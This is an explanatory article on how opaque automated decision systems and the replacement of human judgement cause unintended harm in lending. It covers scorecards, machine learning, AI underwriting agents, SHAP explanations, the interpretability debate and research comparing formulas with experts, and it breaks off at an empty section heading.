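# Black-box decisions and the poor replacement of human judgement: how automated systems cause unintended harm, with evidence from finance

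## What black-box decisions and the replacement of human judgement are

Banks, insurers, trading firms and public agencies leave many decisions about people and money to software, which can cause unintended harm in two main ways. The first is through black-box decisions, where the people who must check a decision, answer for it or live with it cannot reconstruct the reasons for it. This property is called opacity. The second is through poor substitution. Substitution means giving a system all or part of a decision that a person used to make. Even when the reasons for a decision are clear, substitution can cause harm if the system doesn't do everything the person did. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from finance, where lenders automated early and can check a few years later who repaid.

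### One loan application, decided by hand

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a mortgage. Her debt payments, including the new loan, would take 40 per cent of her income. Her savings would cover two years of those payments. She earned little for three months last year while recovering from an operation, and her credit record lists an unpaid phone bill that belongs to somebody else.

Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much and on what terms. In manual underwriting, an analyst reviews the applicant's file against the bank's written guidelines. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a guide for examiners at the US agency that insures bank deposits, calls this a judgmental process.

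A good loan officer does at least five things. The officer gathers facts, including some not covered by any form, such as the reason for the three bad months. The officer also weighs those facts against one another, makes an exception where the guideline fits the case badly, and notices changes over time, for instance that local builders have stopped paying their electricians. Finally, the officer answers for the result, explaining the decision to the applicant and any losses to the manager. Human judgement includes all of this, and means what a person adds to a decision beyond applying a formula. Much of it relies on soft information, which is hard to record in a database, like the story of the operation. The 40 per cent and the credit record are hard information, which fits into numbers and categories.

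Loan officers are a modest standard for judging automated systems. Because most borrowers repay, a single underwriter is unlikely to see enough defaults to learn how to weigh one risk against another, as Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) adds that officers with different experience look at different factors and weigh them differently. One officer might therefore approve an applicant whom another would refuse.

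### Four stages of automation

**Fixed rules** are the simplest form of automation, in which the clerk's checklist becomes code. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, introduced Desktop Underwriter in the mid-1990s. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that the system's early versions largely automated the company's existing manual guidelines. The lender Countrywide wrote the rules for its own system by observing how expert underwriters made decisions.

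Suppose the checklist caps debt payments at 36 per cent of income. The electrician fails this test, and her savings are not considered. The Federal Reserve calls such criteria hurdles and notes that manual lending often has them too. But in an automated system, a person no longer compares the file with the checklist, so no one has the chance to make an exception at that point.

**A statistical scorecard.** Here a modeller collects past loans whose outcomes are known, finds the characteristics that best predict default, and gives each a weight. In its simplest form the applicant's score is a weighted sum,

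S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is its weight. The lender approves when S reaches a cut-off, which it sets according to the loss rate it will accept. By a traditional rule of thumb the modeller needs at least 1,500 defaulted loans to work from. Strength in one place can now offset weakness in another, so if the scorecard includes savings, the electrician may pass.

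Department stores and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks and card issuers did too. Scorecards are older than the coded mortgage checklists of the 1990s. The four stages are ordered by how much judgement the person hands over, and only roughly by date.

When a lender uses a scorecard, a loan officer no longer weighs the applicant's credit record. The Federal Reserve observes that manual underwriting also gives the officer a chance to spot errors in the record, which scoring does not. For example, if somebody else's phone bill is on an electrician's record by mistake, it counts toward the electrician's score without anyone checking it.

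A machine-learning program can fit a far more complex model to the same records, often with hundreds of variables, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. A common type adds together the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Three months of low income might count heavily against an applicant with a short credit history and hardly at all against another applicant, so nobody can read off a single weight for low income.

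At this stage people no longer specify how the factors combine, and often no longer review individual cases. Upstart, a US company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, states that more than 90 per cent of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reported a figure of 91 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. Both figures cover only loans that were made, so they don't measure how many rejected applicants had their case reviewed by a person.

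Any model fitted to past loans, including a scorecard, depends on new applicants resembling past ones. Distribution shift is a change in the world that breaks this resemblance, and a loan officer who never meets applicants has fewer chances to notice it.

**A linked process with AI agents.** An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts in other software. In the fullest version of this stage, agents collect the electrician's documents, work out her income, calculate her score, make the decision and write to her with the result.

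Several banks had parts of such a chain running in 2026. At the Canadian bank TD (2026), agents classify a mortgage applicant's documents, calculate income, check figures against policy, search for discrepancies and write a summary memo for the underwriter. TD says this takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours, and plans to use agents at every step up to the release of the money. It also says the results are more accurate, but gives no figure. Westpac in Australia has five agents in its live lending processes and handles over 32,000 payslips a week, according to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*. Deutsche Bank's technology chief said in Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* that AI has cut some decisions on loans to smaller companies from weeks to minutes, and some on loans to multinationals from months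 to weeks. In 2007 the Federal Reserve considered judgement the only practical approach to large loans of that kind.

TD and Westpac both keep a banker at the end of these steps, but that banker no longer gathers the facts. The underwriter learns how the business operates only if a document describes it and an agent includes it in the memo. A bank's procedures may not account for this change. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks are letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules.

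The business term for this last stage is hyper-automation. The consultancy Gartner (2019) put it first in its list of technology trends for 2020 and defined it as a combination of machine learning, packaged software and automation tools. In Gartner's account, the trend began with robotic process automation, in which software robots repeat an office worker's clicks and keystrokes, but using such robots alone did not count as hyper-automation. DataRobot's *What is Hyperautomation?* (2019) remarked that few people had used the word before Gartner's list came out. Gartner (2020) later conceded that it "means different things for different organizations". A workable definition today is the combined use of rules, software robots, machine-learning models and AI agents to run a whole process with little human action. Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* describes ordinary automation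 as covering tasks "that once required human judgment or action", as though software could take over judgement in the same way as action.

### Approve, refuse or refer

Lenders usually approve applications above one threshold automatically, refuse those below another automatically, and refer the rest to an analyst. Some systems have only two outcomes. Loan Prospector, which Freddie Mac released in 1995, returned either "accept" or "caution" for most conventional loans, and a "caution" loan could still qualify after manual underwriting.

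An analyst who departs from the system's recommendation makes an override. The FDIC calls it a low-side override when the bank lends to someone who fell short of the system's criteria, and a high-side override when it refuses someone who met them. It also sorts overrides by reason. An informational override is based on a fact that the score left out, a policy override on a special rule for some type of application, and an intuitional override on the analyst's own judgement. If the electrician's score falls in the band that an analyst sees, she may get an informational override by proving that the phone bill is not hers.

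Lenders and regulators have argued for decades about how wide that band should be. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that a consumer may have no chance to correct a false record before the score decides the case, but also that overrides and second reviews bring back the subjectivity that scoring was meant to remove. FDIC examiners treat a rising number of exceptions to lending policy as a possible sign of weakening standards. They also follow up when there are almost no exceptions, because the policy may be too vague to set any limit.

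Designs that use agents keep this split. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) tests agents that accept, reject or refer applications for business insurance, and describes the aim as sorting the work so that difficult files go to human underwriters. The Dutch bank ING goes further by using a pilot agent in the middle band, mainly to analyse mortgage applications that would normally need manual assessment and suggest ways to move them forward. An employee still makes every final decision, but now starts from the agent's analysis.

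### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in the 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, traced opacity to three sources.

Deliberate secrecy is the most familiar source of opacity. A firm hides its method from competitors, or from customers who might game it. Freddie Mac published its manual rules but kept Loan Prospector's algorithm secret, so lenders relied on its recommendations without seeing the rules behind them. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan had to work out what had changed partly from lenders' remarks in the trade press, including reports that the system accepted borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72 per cent of their income.

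Even when nothing is secret, a decision can be opaque to people who lack the expertise to read code or a statistical model. A bank could send the electrician its entire scorecard and she might still not understand how it reached its decision.

Opacity caused by complexity at scale is peculiar to machine learning. When a model combines very many variables in ways that no person chose, even its builders may be unable to follow how it turns an input into an output. Disclosing the model or training people to read it does not help much. A firm can instead use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow, or add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate method.

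Linked agents add a difficulty that does not fit neatly into Burrell's scheme. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage application in which four agents assess credit, verify income, value the property and make the decision. Each agent keeps a full log, but in its own database and format. An investigator finds the credit agent's record, with a score of 738 and a recommendation to proceed to income verification, but cannot tell from it whether any verification followed. Nobody hid anything and each log is readable by itself, but no record shows how each agent used the previous one's output. This is a problem of record-keeping more than of mathematics. Errors can also pass from one agent to the next.

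### Why opacity and poor substitution are separate faults

A transparent rule can still be a poor replacement for human judgement. Anyone can understand the 36 per cent cap, but it excludes the electrician regardless of her savings. Some of the worst recorded harm came from rules about this simple.

A 2001 conference paper by Nigro, of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, gives a milder case from real loan data. Strict use of one bank's custom scorecard refused more low- and moderate-income applicants than a "naive" judgmental system did. The paper identifies the variables responsible, so opacity was not the problem. Whether the extra refusals were mistakes depends on how many of those applicants would have repaid.

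An opaque system can also replace human judgement well. A model fitted to many loans can predict default better than a loan officer who has seen only a few defaults, and applicants may benefit even though nobody can explain its decisions to them. When a system is opaque and also replaces judgement poorly, the opacity makes the poor replacement harder to detect, because nobody can see which part of the old job the system fails to do.

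### Harm to whom

Unintended harm is a loss or wrong that results from using a system and that its owner did not intend. This excludes fraud and deliberate discrimination. A refusal alone does not count either, since some applicants would not have repaid. A lender harms an applicant when it refuses her because of a false record or grants her a loan she cannot afford. Bad loans, lost customers and penalties harm the firm.

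Harm to the market is harder to see, because each decision may look sound. Automation applies one way of deciding to many cases at once. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, in a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated Banks* (2023), argues that this magnifies bias and makes its effects harder to reverse. Automation can spread lending standards in the same way. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared lenders that were early users of Loan Prospector, which had new statistical rules, with early users of Desktop Underwriter, which mostly had the old manual ones. Loan Prospector raised lending at high multiples of income by about 10 per cent. House prices rose by a further 1.8 per cent over three years where its users' market share was one standard deviation higher. Prices in different places also moved more closely together when their lenders shared systems. Automated underwriting shortened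 the wait for a loan by only about four days on average, so the new rules seem to have mattered more than the speed.

Foote and colleagues had earlier concluded that the technology did not materially affect house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this conclusion rested partly on the assumption that lenders adopted the systems all at once, when adoption was gradual. Their comparison is the stronger evidence for an effect on local prices, but it is far less certain how much of the national boom that effect explains.

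### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show how a harm might arise and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Field studies in lending involve real borrowers and real money, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lent to them, so whether those it refused would have repaid remains a guess. A good field study also needs a reason, unrelated to the borrowers, why some lenders used a system and others did not. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used lenders' history of selling loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

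Controlled experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to conditions. They are well suited to testing whether a person who checks an automated system shows automation bias or algorithm aversion. Automation bias is following the system's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is rejecting the output when following it would give better results. These experiments are less realistic, however, because a volunteer judging invented loan files has little to lose.

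Official inquiries and case reports can trace a single failure from the system's design to the harm it caused, often using internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. Because they are written only after something has gone badly wrong, they can't show how often systems fail. Surveys are limited to what firms are willing to report about themselves. Tests measure how a system performs on the tasks its testers set. Legal records establish what duties a firm had, but they establish what it did only where a court ruled on the facts, and many disputes settle before then.

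## Theory: how opacity lets errors pass and whether explanations help

All models make mistakes, even those that anyone can read. Opacity matters because people usually get several chances to catch a mistake before it harms someone, and an opaque model removes most of those chances.

### From an ordinary error to harm

Suppose a lender used to send its weakest applications to one office with experienced staff. Loans from that office defaulted more often than others, so a model fitted to the lender's records treats the office's code as a sign of risk. Then the lender reorganises, and the same office starts handling all self-employed applicants. When the electrician applies, the code raises her estimated risk enough for the lender to refuse her.

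The developer had the earliest chance to prevent this. In a scorecard the office code would have its own weight, and the developer would probably ask why it was there. A model made of hundreds of small trees has no single weight for the code. Testing the model on old loans would not expose the problem, because the pattern was true in those loans. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a neural network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in some images. The word identified the X-ray equipment and was unrelated to the patient's lungs. Such a model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new machines.

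*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The guard can correct the system because the video is independent evidence. A credit analyst reviewing a refusal rarely has such evidence, because any default would be in the future and the file mostly holds facts that the model has already used. The electrician's file may look sound, but the analyst still can't tell whether the refusal reflects a real danger or a meaningless code.

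Opacity also makes it hard to add a fact from outside the file. If the analyst learns about the operation, how far to lower the estimate depends on how heavily the model counted the three bad months, which the analyst doesn't know. Rudin gives a parallel from US courts, where judges use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

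The electrician could object only if she knew what to object to. She might find the stranger's phone bill by checking her credit record, but she would never guess that an office code counted against her. Long lists of inputs make this worse. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, as Rudin assumes, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent, and nobody can see which entries mattered.

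Finally, the firm may be unable to say who was at fault. The records were accurate, the developer's tests gave good results, the manager who reorganised the offices did not know that the code mattered, and the analyst followed the recommendation. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and it is wider when the model comes from an outside supplier. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, cites a UK survey in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Rudin adds that a company selling a model profits from it but is not necessarily responsible for individual predictions. If no one is clearly at fault, no one is likely to fix the model, and it will treat the next self-employed applicant the same way.

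This can be avoided, because a lender that counted refusals by office would notice a jump after the reorganisation even if it didn't understand the model.

### How a Shapley value explains a score

Many firms respond to opacity with post-hoc explanations, and one of the most widely used tools is SHAP. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model, the players are facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a baseline.

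A hypothetical model uses two facts about an applicant, low income and a short credit history. The predicted default risk is 10 per cent at baseline, 14 per cent with low income alone, 12 per cent with a short history alone and 25 per cent with both. An applicant with both is therefore 15 percentage points above the baseline. We can divide those points between the two facts by adding the facts one at a time, in each possible order, and averaging the points each fact adds.

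| Order | Added by low income | Added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then history | 14 − 10 = 4 | 25 − 14 = 11 |
| History first, then income | 25 − 12 = 13 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The general formula does the same for any number of facts n:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over every group of facts that leaves out fact i, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the predicted risk when the model has only those facts. With two facts in total, each bracketed weight is ½.

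The scores always add up to the whole gap, here 8.5 + 6.5 = 15. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that in practice the baseline is usually the model's average prediction. SHAP is appealing in large part because, as the same paper notes, no other method of dividing the credit makes the scores add up this way and also meets three other conditions, one of which is that facts with equal effects get equal scores.

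Now suppose the lender refuses anyone at 20 per cent or above. Neither fact alone would have caused a refusal, since 14 and 12 are both below the threshold. The combination caused it by adding 25 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 9 points beyond the two separate effects. Shapley's rule splits those 9 points equally, which *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises as uninformative. Income gets 4 + 4.5 points and history gets 2 + 4.5, so the scores don't show the effect of the combination separately.

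A second invented lender's model gives 21 per cent for low income alone, 19 per cent for a short history alone and 25 per cent for both. Income adds 11 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 8.5. History adds 9 or 4, so its score is 6.5. The explanation is identical to the first lender's, but here low income alone is enough for a refusal. An applicant who waits until her credit history is longer would get a loan from the first lender, at 14 per cent, and another refusal from the second, at 21 per cent.

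*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that individual Shapley values cannot show how facts work together, and describes extended versions that report interactions separately. These would help explain how two facts interact, but a model with 500 variables has 124,750 pairs, not counting combinations of three, so a complete report would soon be as hard to follow as the model.

A counterfactual explanation would serve this applicant better. It identifies a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as a longer credit history at the first lender. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider such explanations more suitable for ordinary customers than technical scores are. A reviewer would still learn little from one about the rest of the model, and Rudin objects that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person to make.

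### Where explanation methods stand

The interaction problem arises even when the calculation is exactly right. Other faults arise because a real model needs a value for every variable, so the method has to define what "the model has only the facts in S" means. SHAP fills the gaps with averages, and the results can be badly misleading.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example of a model with two yes-or-no inputs. The model returns 1 whenever the first input is yes. When the first is no, it returns 1.5 if the second is yes and −0.5 if the second is no. When both are yes, changing the second input has no effect, so only the first one matters. But the average output is 0.75 with neither input fixed, 1 with the first fixed at yes, and 1.25 with the second fixed at yes. The first input therefore adds 0.25 if it enters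 first and subtracts 0.25 if it enters second, so its score, the average of the two, is zero and the second input gets all the credit.

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to SHAP's averaging and keep Shapley's rule for sharing credit among inputs. Their corrected version starts by using logic to determine which inputs are enough to guarantee the result. Their example proves that SHAP can rank inputs in the wrong order, but it uses an artificial model with four possible cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens in lending.

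Shapley scores also depend on how a tool handles correlated variables. When low income and short history tend to go together, a tool can fill in a missing history from all applicants or only from those with low incomes, and the two choices give different scores. Under the second approach, a variable that has no effect on the model's output can still receive a score. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists sensitivity to correlation among the weaknesses of Shapley-based methods. It also notes that an exact calculation must in general cover all 2ᵖ groups of p variables, so tools often estimate the scores.

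Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a similar view of post-hoc methods generally. A tiny change in an applicant's data can produce a very different explanation. An explanation can also be plausible but wrong, and there is no accepted test of whether it is correct. They recommend using several methods together for complex models. That gives a reviewer more information, but the reviewer still has to decide which method to believe when they disagree.

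Language models can write out reasons for their own answers, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these reasons do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion. They regard explaining such models as extremely hard, although they mention research that partly traces the steps inside a model. The warning matters for linked processes in which an agent writes the underwriter's memo. A SHAP score is at least calculated from the model's outputs, whereas the agent's well-written reason for discounting some income may be unrelated to how it reached that decision.

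### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can follow from the start, instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. Her central objection is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which.

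An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misstate how the model produced them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that closely imitates COMPAS might use race even if COMPAS does not. For the same reason, a lender's explanation could name a variable that the lender's model never used.

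Rudin calls the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better, a myth for data made up of meaningful, well-organised variables, which describes most credit files. Her technical argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many datasets have a great many models with nearly the same accuracy. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that are simple enough to understand.

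Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this should hold only when the outcome is noisy, meaning that two cases with identical data can turn out differently. Noise makes good models harder to tell apart, and makes complicated models less accurate when they fit accidents in the data. Loan default is noisy in this sense, but recognising a chair in a photograph is not, and complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. On this argument, a lender that automates the whole process could score applicants with a simple model but would still need a complex one to read their documents.

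Later research supports the general claim. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites proofs that simpler models with competitive accuracy exist for noisy tabular data, and methods for finding whole sets of good, small decision trees. In credit, Rudin's main evidence is a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which shows each variable's effect separately, and won a prize from FICO. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on those data. This evidence covers one dataset and comes from a member of the winning team.

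An awkward consequence of the Rashomon argument is that models with the same overall accuracy can produce different decisions about the same person, so the electrician might get her loan under one and not under another. Choosing the readable model gives her a true account of why she was refused under that model, but it doesn't show that she was a bad risk. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) also notes that having several good models raises doubts about how to compare their explanations.

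### London's reply: reliability before reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues that people can have good grounds to trust a method they cannot explain. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons, by contrast, had a clear theory for radical mastectomy, which was that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, London values careful testing over explanation, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy.

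He thinks a developer should test the system on the exact task it will perform, in varied settings, and compare its performance with that of the people who now do the job, because accuracy on old data is not enough. He also thinks the developer should keep checking the system afterwards and that nobody should use it for any other task.

Much of the disagreement with Rudin depends on whether readable models have to be less accurate. London's objection to simpler models no longer holds if a readable model predicts equally well. If the black box is clearly more accurate, Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations still applies, but someone must weigh it against the extra mistakes the simpler model would make.

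London also points out that human reasons are opaque. Doctors draw on associations they cannot fully describe, and anyone can invent a respectable reason afterwards. A loan officer who cites "unstable income" may have been reacting to something else. It would therefore be unfair to demand more transparency from software than loan officers provide. However, an officer can answer a question about a particular file and change the decision after hearing about the operation.

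Reliability is hard to demonstrate in lending because a lender may wait years to see whether a loan succeeds or fails, whereas a hospital can often check a diagnosis with another test. In the office-code example, refusing the electrician and others like her also prevents the lender from discovering that they were good risks. The lender would have to approve some of them anyway to find out.

Others question how much accuracy helps if people won't use the system. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability partly on the ground that clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate black box. Justin Blackman's review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. By that standard, a score that automatically refuses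 applicants needs more justification than one that a capable analyst weighs with other evidence.

### When should a regulator limit complexity?

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models the dispute mathematically. A lender builds a credit model, and a regulator with somewhat different aims oversees it. The regulator cannot take in the whole of a complex model, only a summary of how its predictions vary with a few chosen variables. It can require a model simple enough to understand completely, or allow a complex one and set limits on the summary.

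Write f for the lender's ideal predictions and g for the regulator's. When the two differ, the regulator does better by allowing complexity if

min E[(f − g − s)²] < min E[(g − t)²].

E is the average over applicants, s can be any linear formula in the summary's variables, and t any linear formula in the simple model's variables. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is what the regulator would lose by restricting its preferred model to a simple formula. Complexity is worth allowing when the disagreement is easier to describe than the regulator's preferred model. If lender and regulator differ only over which group of applicants matters most, then under the theory it is best not to limit complexity at all, because a fully flexible model can be right for every group. That result does not account for errors from limited data.

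In a second theorem, Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator should pick the variables for the summary that best describe the disagreement. Many explanation tools instead pick those that best describe a model's average behaviour. In their hypothetical example, a home-equity credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. A regulator worried about recessions should look at how the model treats that credit line, even if past defaults explain more of the score.

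They tried this on about 300,000 US credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear formula with five. In one test the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and non-minority applicants. The results below assume that the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85 per cent.

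| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, limits on a general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, limits on a targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The complex model with a targeted summary beat the simple model on both measures. However, the tiny approval gap depends partly on the 85 per cent cut-off. Average predicted repayment still differed by 4.0 percentage points between the groups, down from 10.1. The targeted summary also beat the simple model in a second test, about losses in a recession, which assumed that a set of recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and all repay in good ones.

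Blattner and colleagues' study is good evidence against requiring a five-variable formula. Rudin, however, considers plain linear models too simple and favours additive models and carefully optimised trees. The study is weaker evidence against her view because its main comparison includes neither.

The theory also has a more basic limit when applied to unintended harm. It assumes the regulator knows what it disagrees with the lender about, and so knows where to look. In the office-code example, the lender and the regulator would both want the error removed, but neither would think to include the code in the summary.

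Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that supervisors could accept a complex model that falls a little short of their standards for explanation if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The firm would have to test it often for stability, monitor its outputs and be ready to switch it off. As a first step, supervisors could make developers justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under varied conditions. Rudin similarly proposed in 2018 that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

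## Theory: what is lost when a system replaces a person's judgement

Even a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends can do harm if it leaves out something loan officers used to do. The extent of the harm depends on how good the officers' judgement was. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and the formulas have mostly done better.

### Why simple formulas often beat experts

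In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert forms an opinion from the facts of a case, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the facts. The formulas were usually more accurate, and later research found the same. Meehl's 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites an analysis of 136 studies, of which no more than 5 per cent favoured the clinician. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes several hundred such comparisons. Algorithms were more accurate than people in about half of them and about as accurate in the rest.

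The formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tried to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 of their graduate students. A formula with statistically fitted weights for test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.38 with the professors' ratings. Giving the three facts equal weight raised this to 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19, although Dawes could use just 23 students for that comparison. Equal weights can predict better because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights start to do better once there are about 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula.

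Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study Dawes cites, doctors graded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the severity of each case. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the same doctors' grades did predict survival.

These contests mostly test one of the loan officer's five tasks, weighing the facts. Dawes knew of no study in which experts won when both sides had the same recorded information. That claim doesn't cover an officer who asks about the electrician's three bad months and hears about the operation. However, Kahneman and colleagues report that simple formulas are often more accurate even when the experts know more.

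Dawes also describes a test in which Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average the officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms. Libby then built a formula to imitate each officer's judgements, a technique called bootstrapping, and the formulas were right about 72 per cent, an apparent and rare win for the experts. But after another researcher, Goldberg, adjusted the ratios for their skewed distributions, nearly three-quarters of the new formulas beat the officer they imitated.

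### Inconsistency as a cost of human judgement

A formula that imitates a person can outperform that person because it applies their usual policy every time. Kahneman and colleagues use "noise" to mean chance differences between judgements that should be the same. They helped two financial firms measure it by asking about 70 professionals at one and 50 at the other to put a dollar figure on every case in a set of realistic files. Executives expected any two people to differ by 5 to 10 per cent, but the average difference was 48 per cent at one firm and 60 per cent at the other. Each difference is a percentage of the pair's average, so $600 and $1,000 differ by 50 per cent. People with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else.

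Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein developed the argument in a 2021 book, also called *Noise*. Its figures for an insurance company, which appear in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, include a median difference of 55 per cent between underwriters who priced identical policies. Kahneman explains in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that bias is the average error and noise is the variability of the errors. For squared errors, the two add up exactly:

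average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

Suppose the right price for a loan is 100. Two officers who quote 80 and 120 are right on average, but their average squared error is 400. A formula that always quotes 110 has a squared error of 100, so it does better on this measure even though it overcharges every borrower.

Overcharging everybody is still a harm, and customers can't avoid it by trying another branch. Sibony accepts that algorithms can introduce this kind of systematic bias, but thinks firms should correct the algorithms instead of giving them up. The audits measured only how much the professionals disagreed, not how close they were to the right answer, so they don't show how much accuracy a formula would have added.

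### Judges against a model

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared people with a model on a much larger scale, and dealt with two problems that most earlier comparisons had ignored. It studied New York City judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, these judges must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. The data in the 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The model used boosted trees and drew on age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race.

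Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those they released missed a court date. To check whether judges had understood the risk but were reluctant to jail people, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day, so judges at the same courthouse had similar mixes of defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had ranked defendants as the model did, all of their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 per cent, but only a third did.

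The stricter group's jailing rate was 6.6 percentage points higher, and the extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. If the model had chosen whom to detain, the same reduction would have required an increase of only 2.8 points. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a formula that predicted what judges would usually do, much like Libby's imitations of loan officers. With that formula the increase would have been 4.7 points, halfway between the other two figures, so about half of the model's advantage here came from consistency alone. Whatever made a judge depart from the usual decision, such as the defendant's manner in court, made the decisions worse on average.

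In a simulation where the model ranked every defendant, missed court dates fell by 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate. Alternatively, the jailing rate could fall by 41.9 per cent without increasing missed court dates. These figures assume that judges always comply with the model, and Kleinberg and colleagues present them as a measure of what is possible. They expect that courts would use such a model as an aid to judges.

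### A measurable stand-in for the real goal

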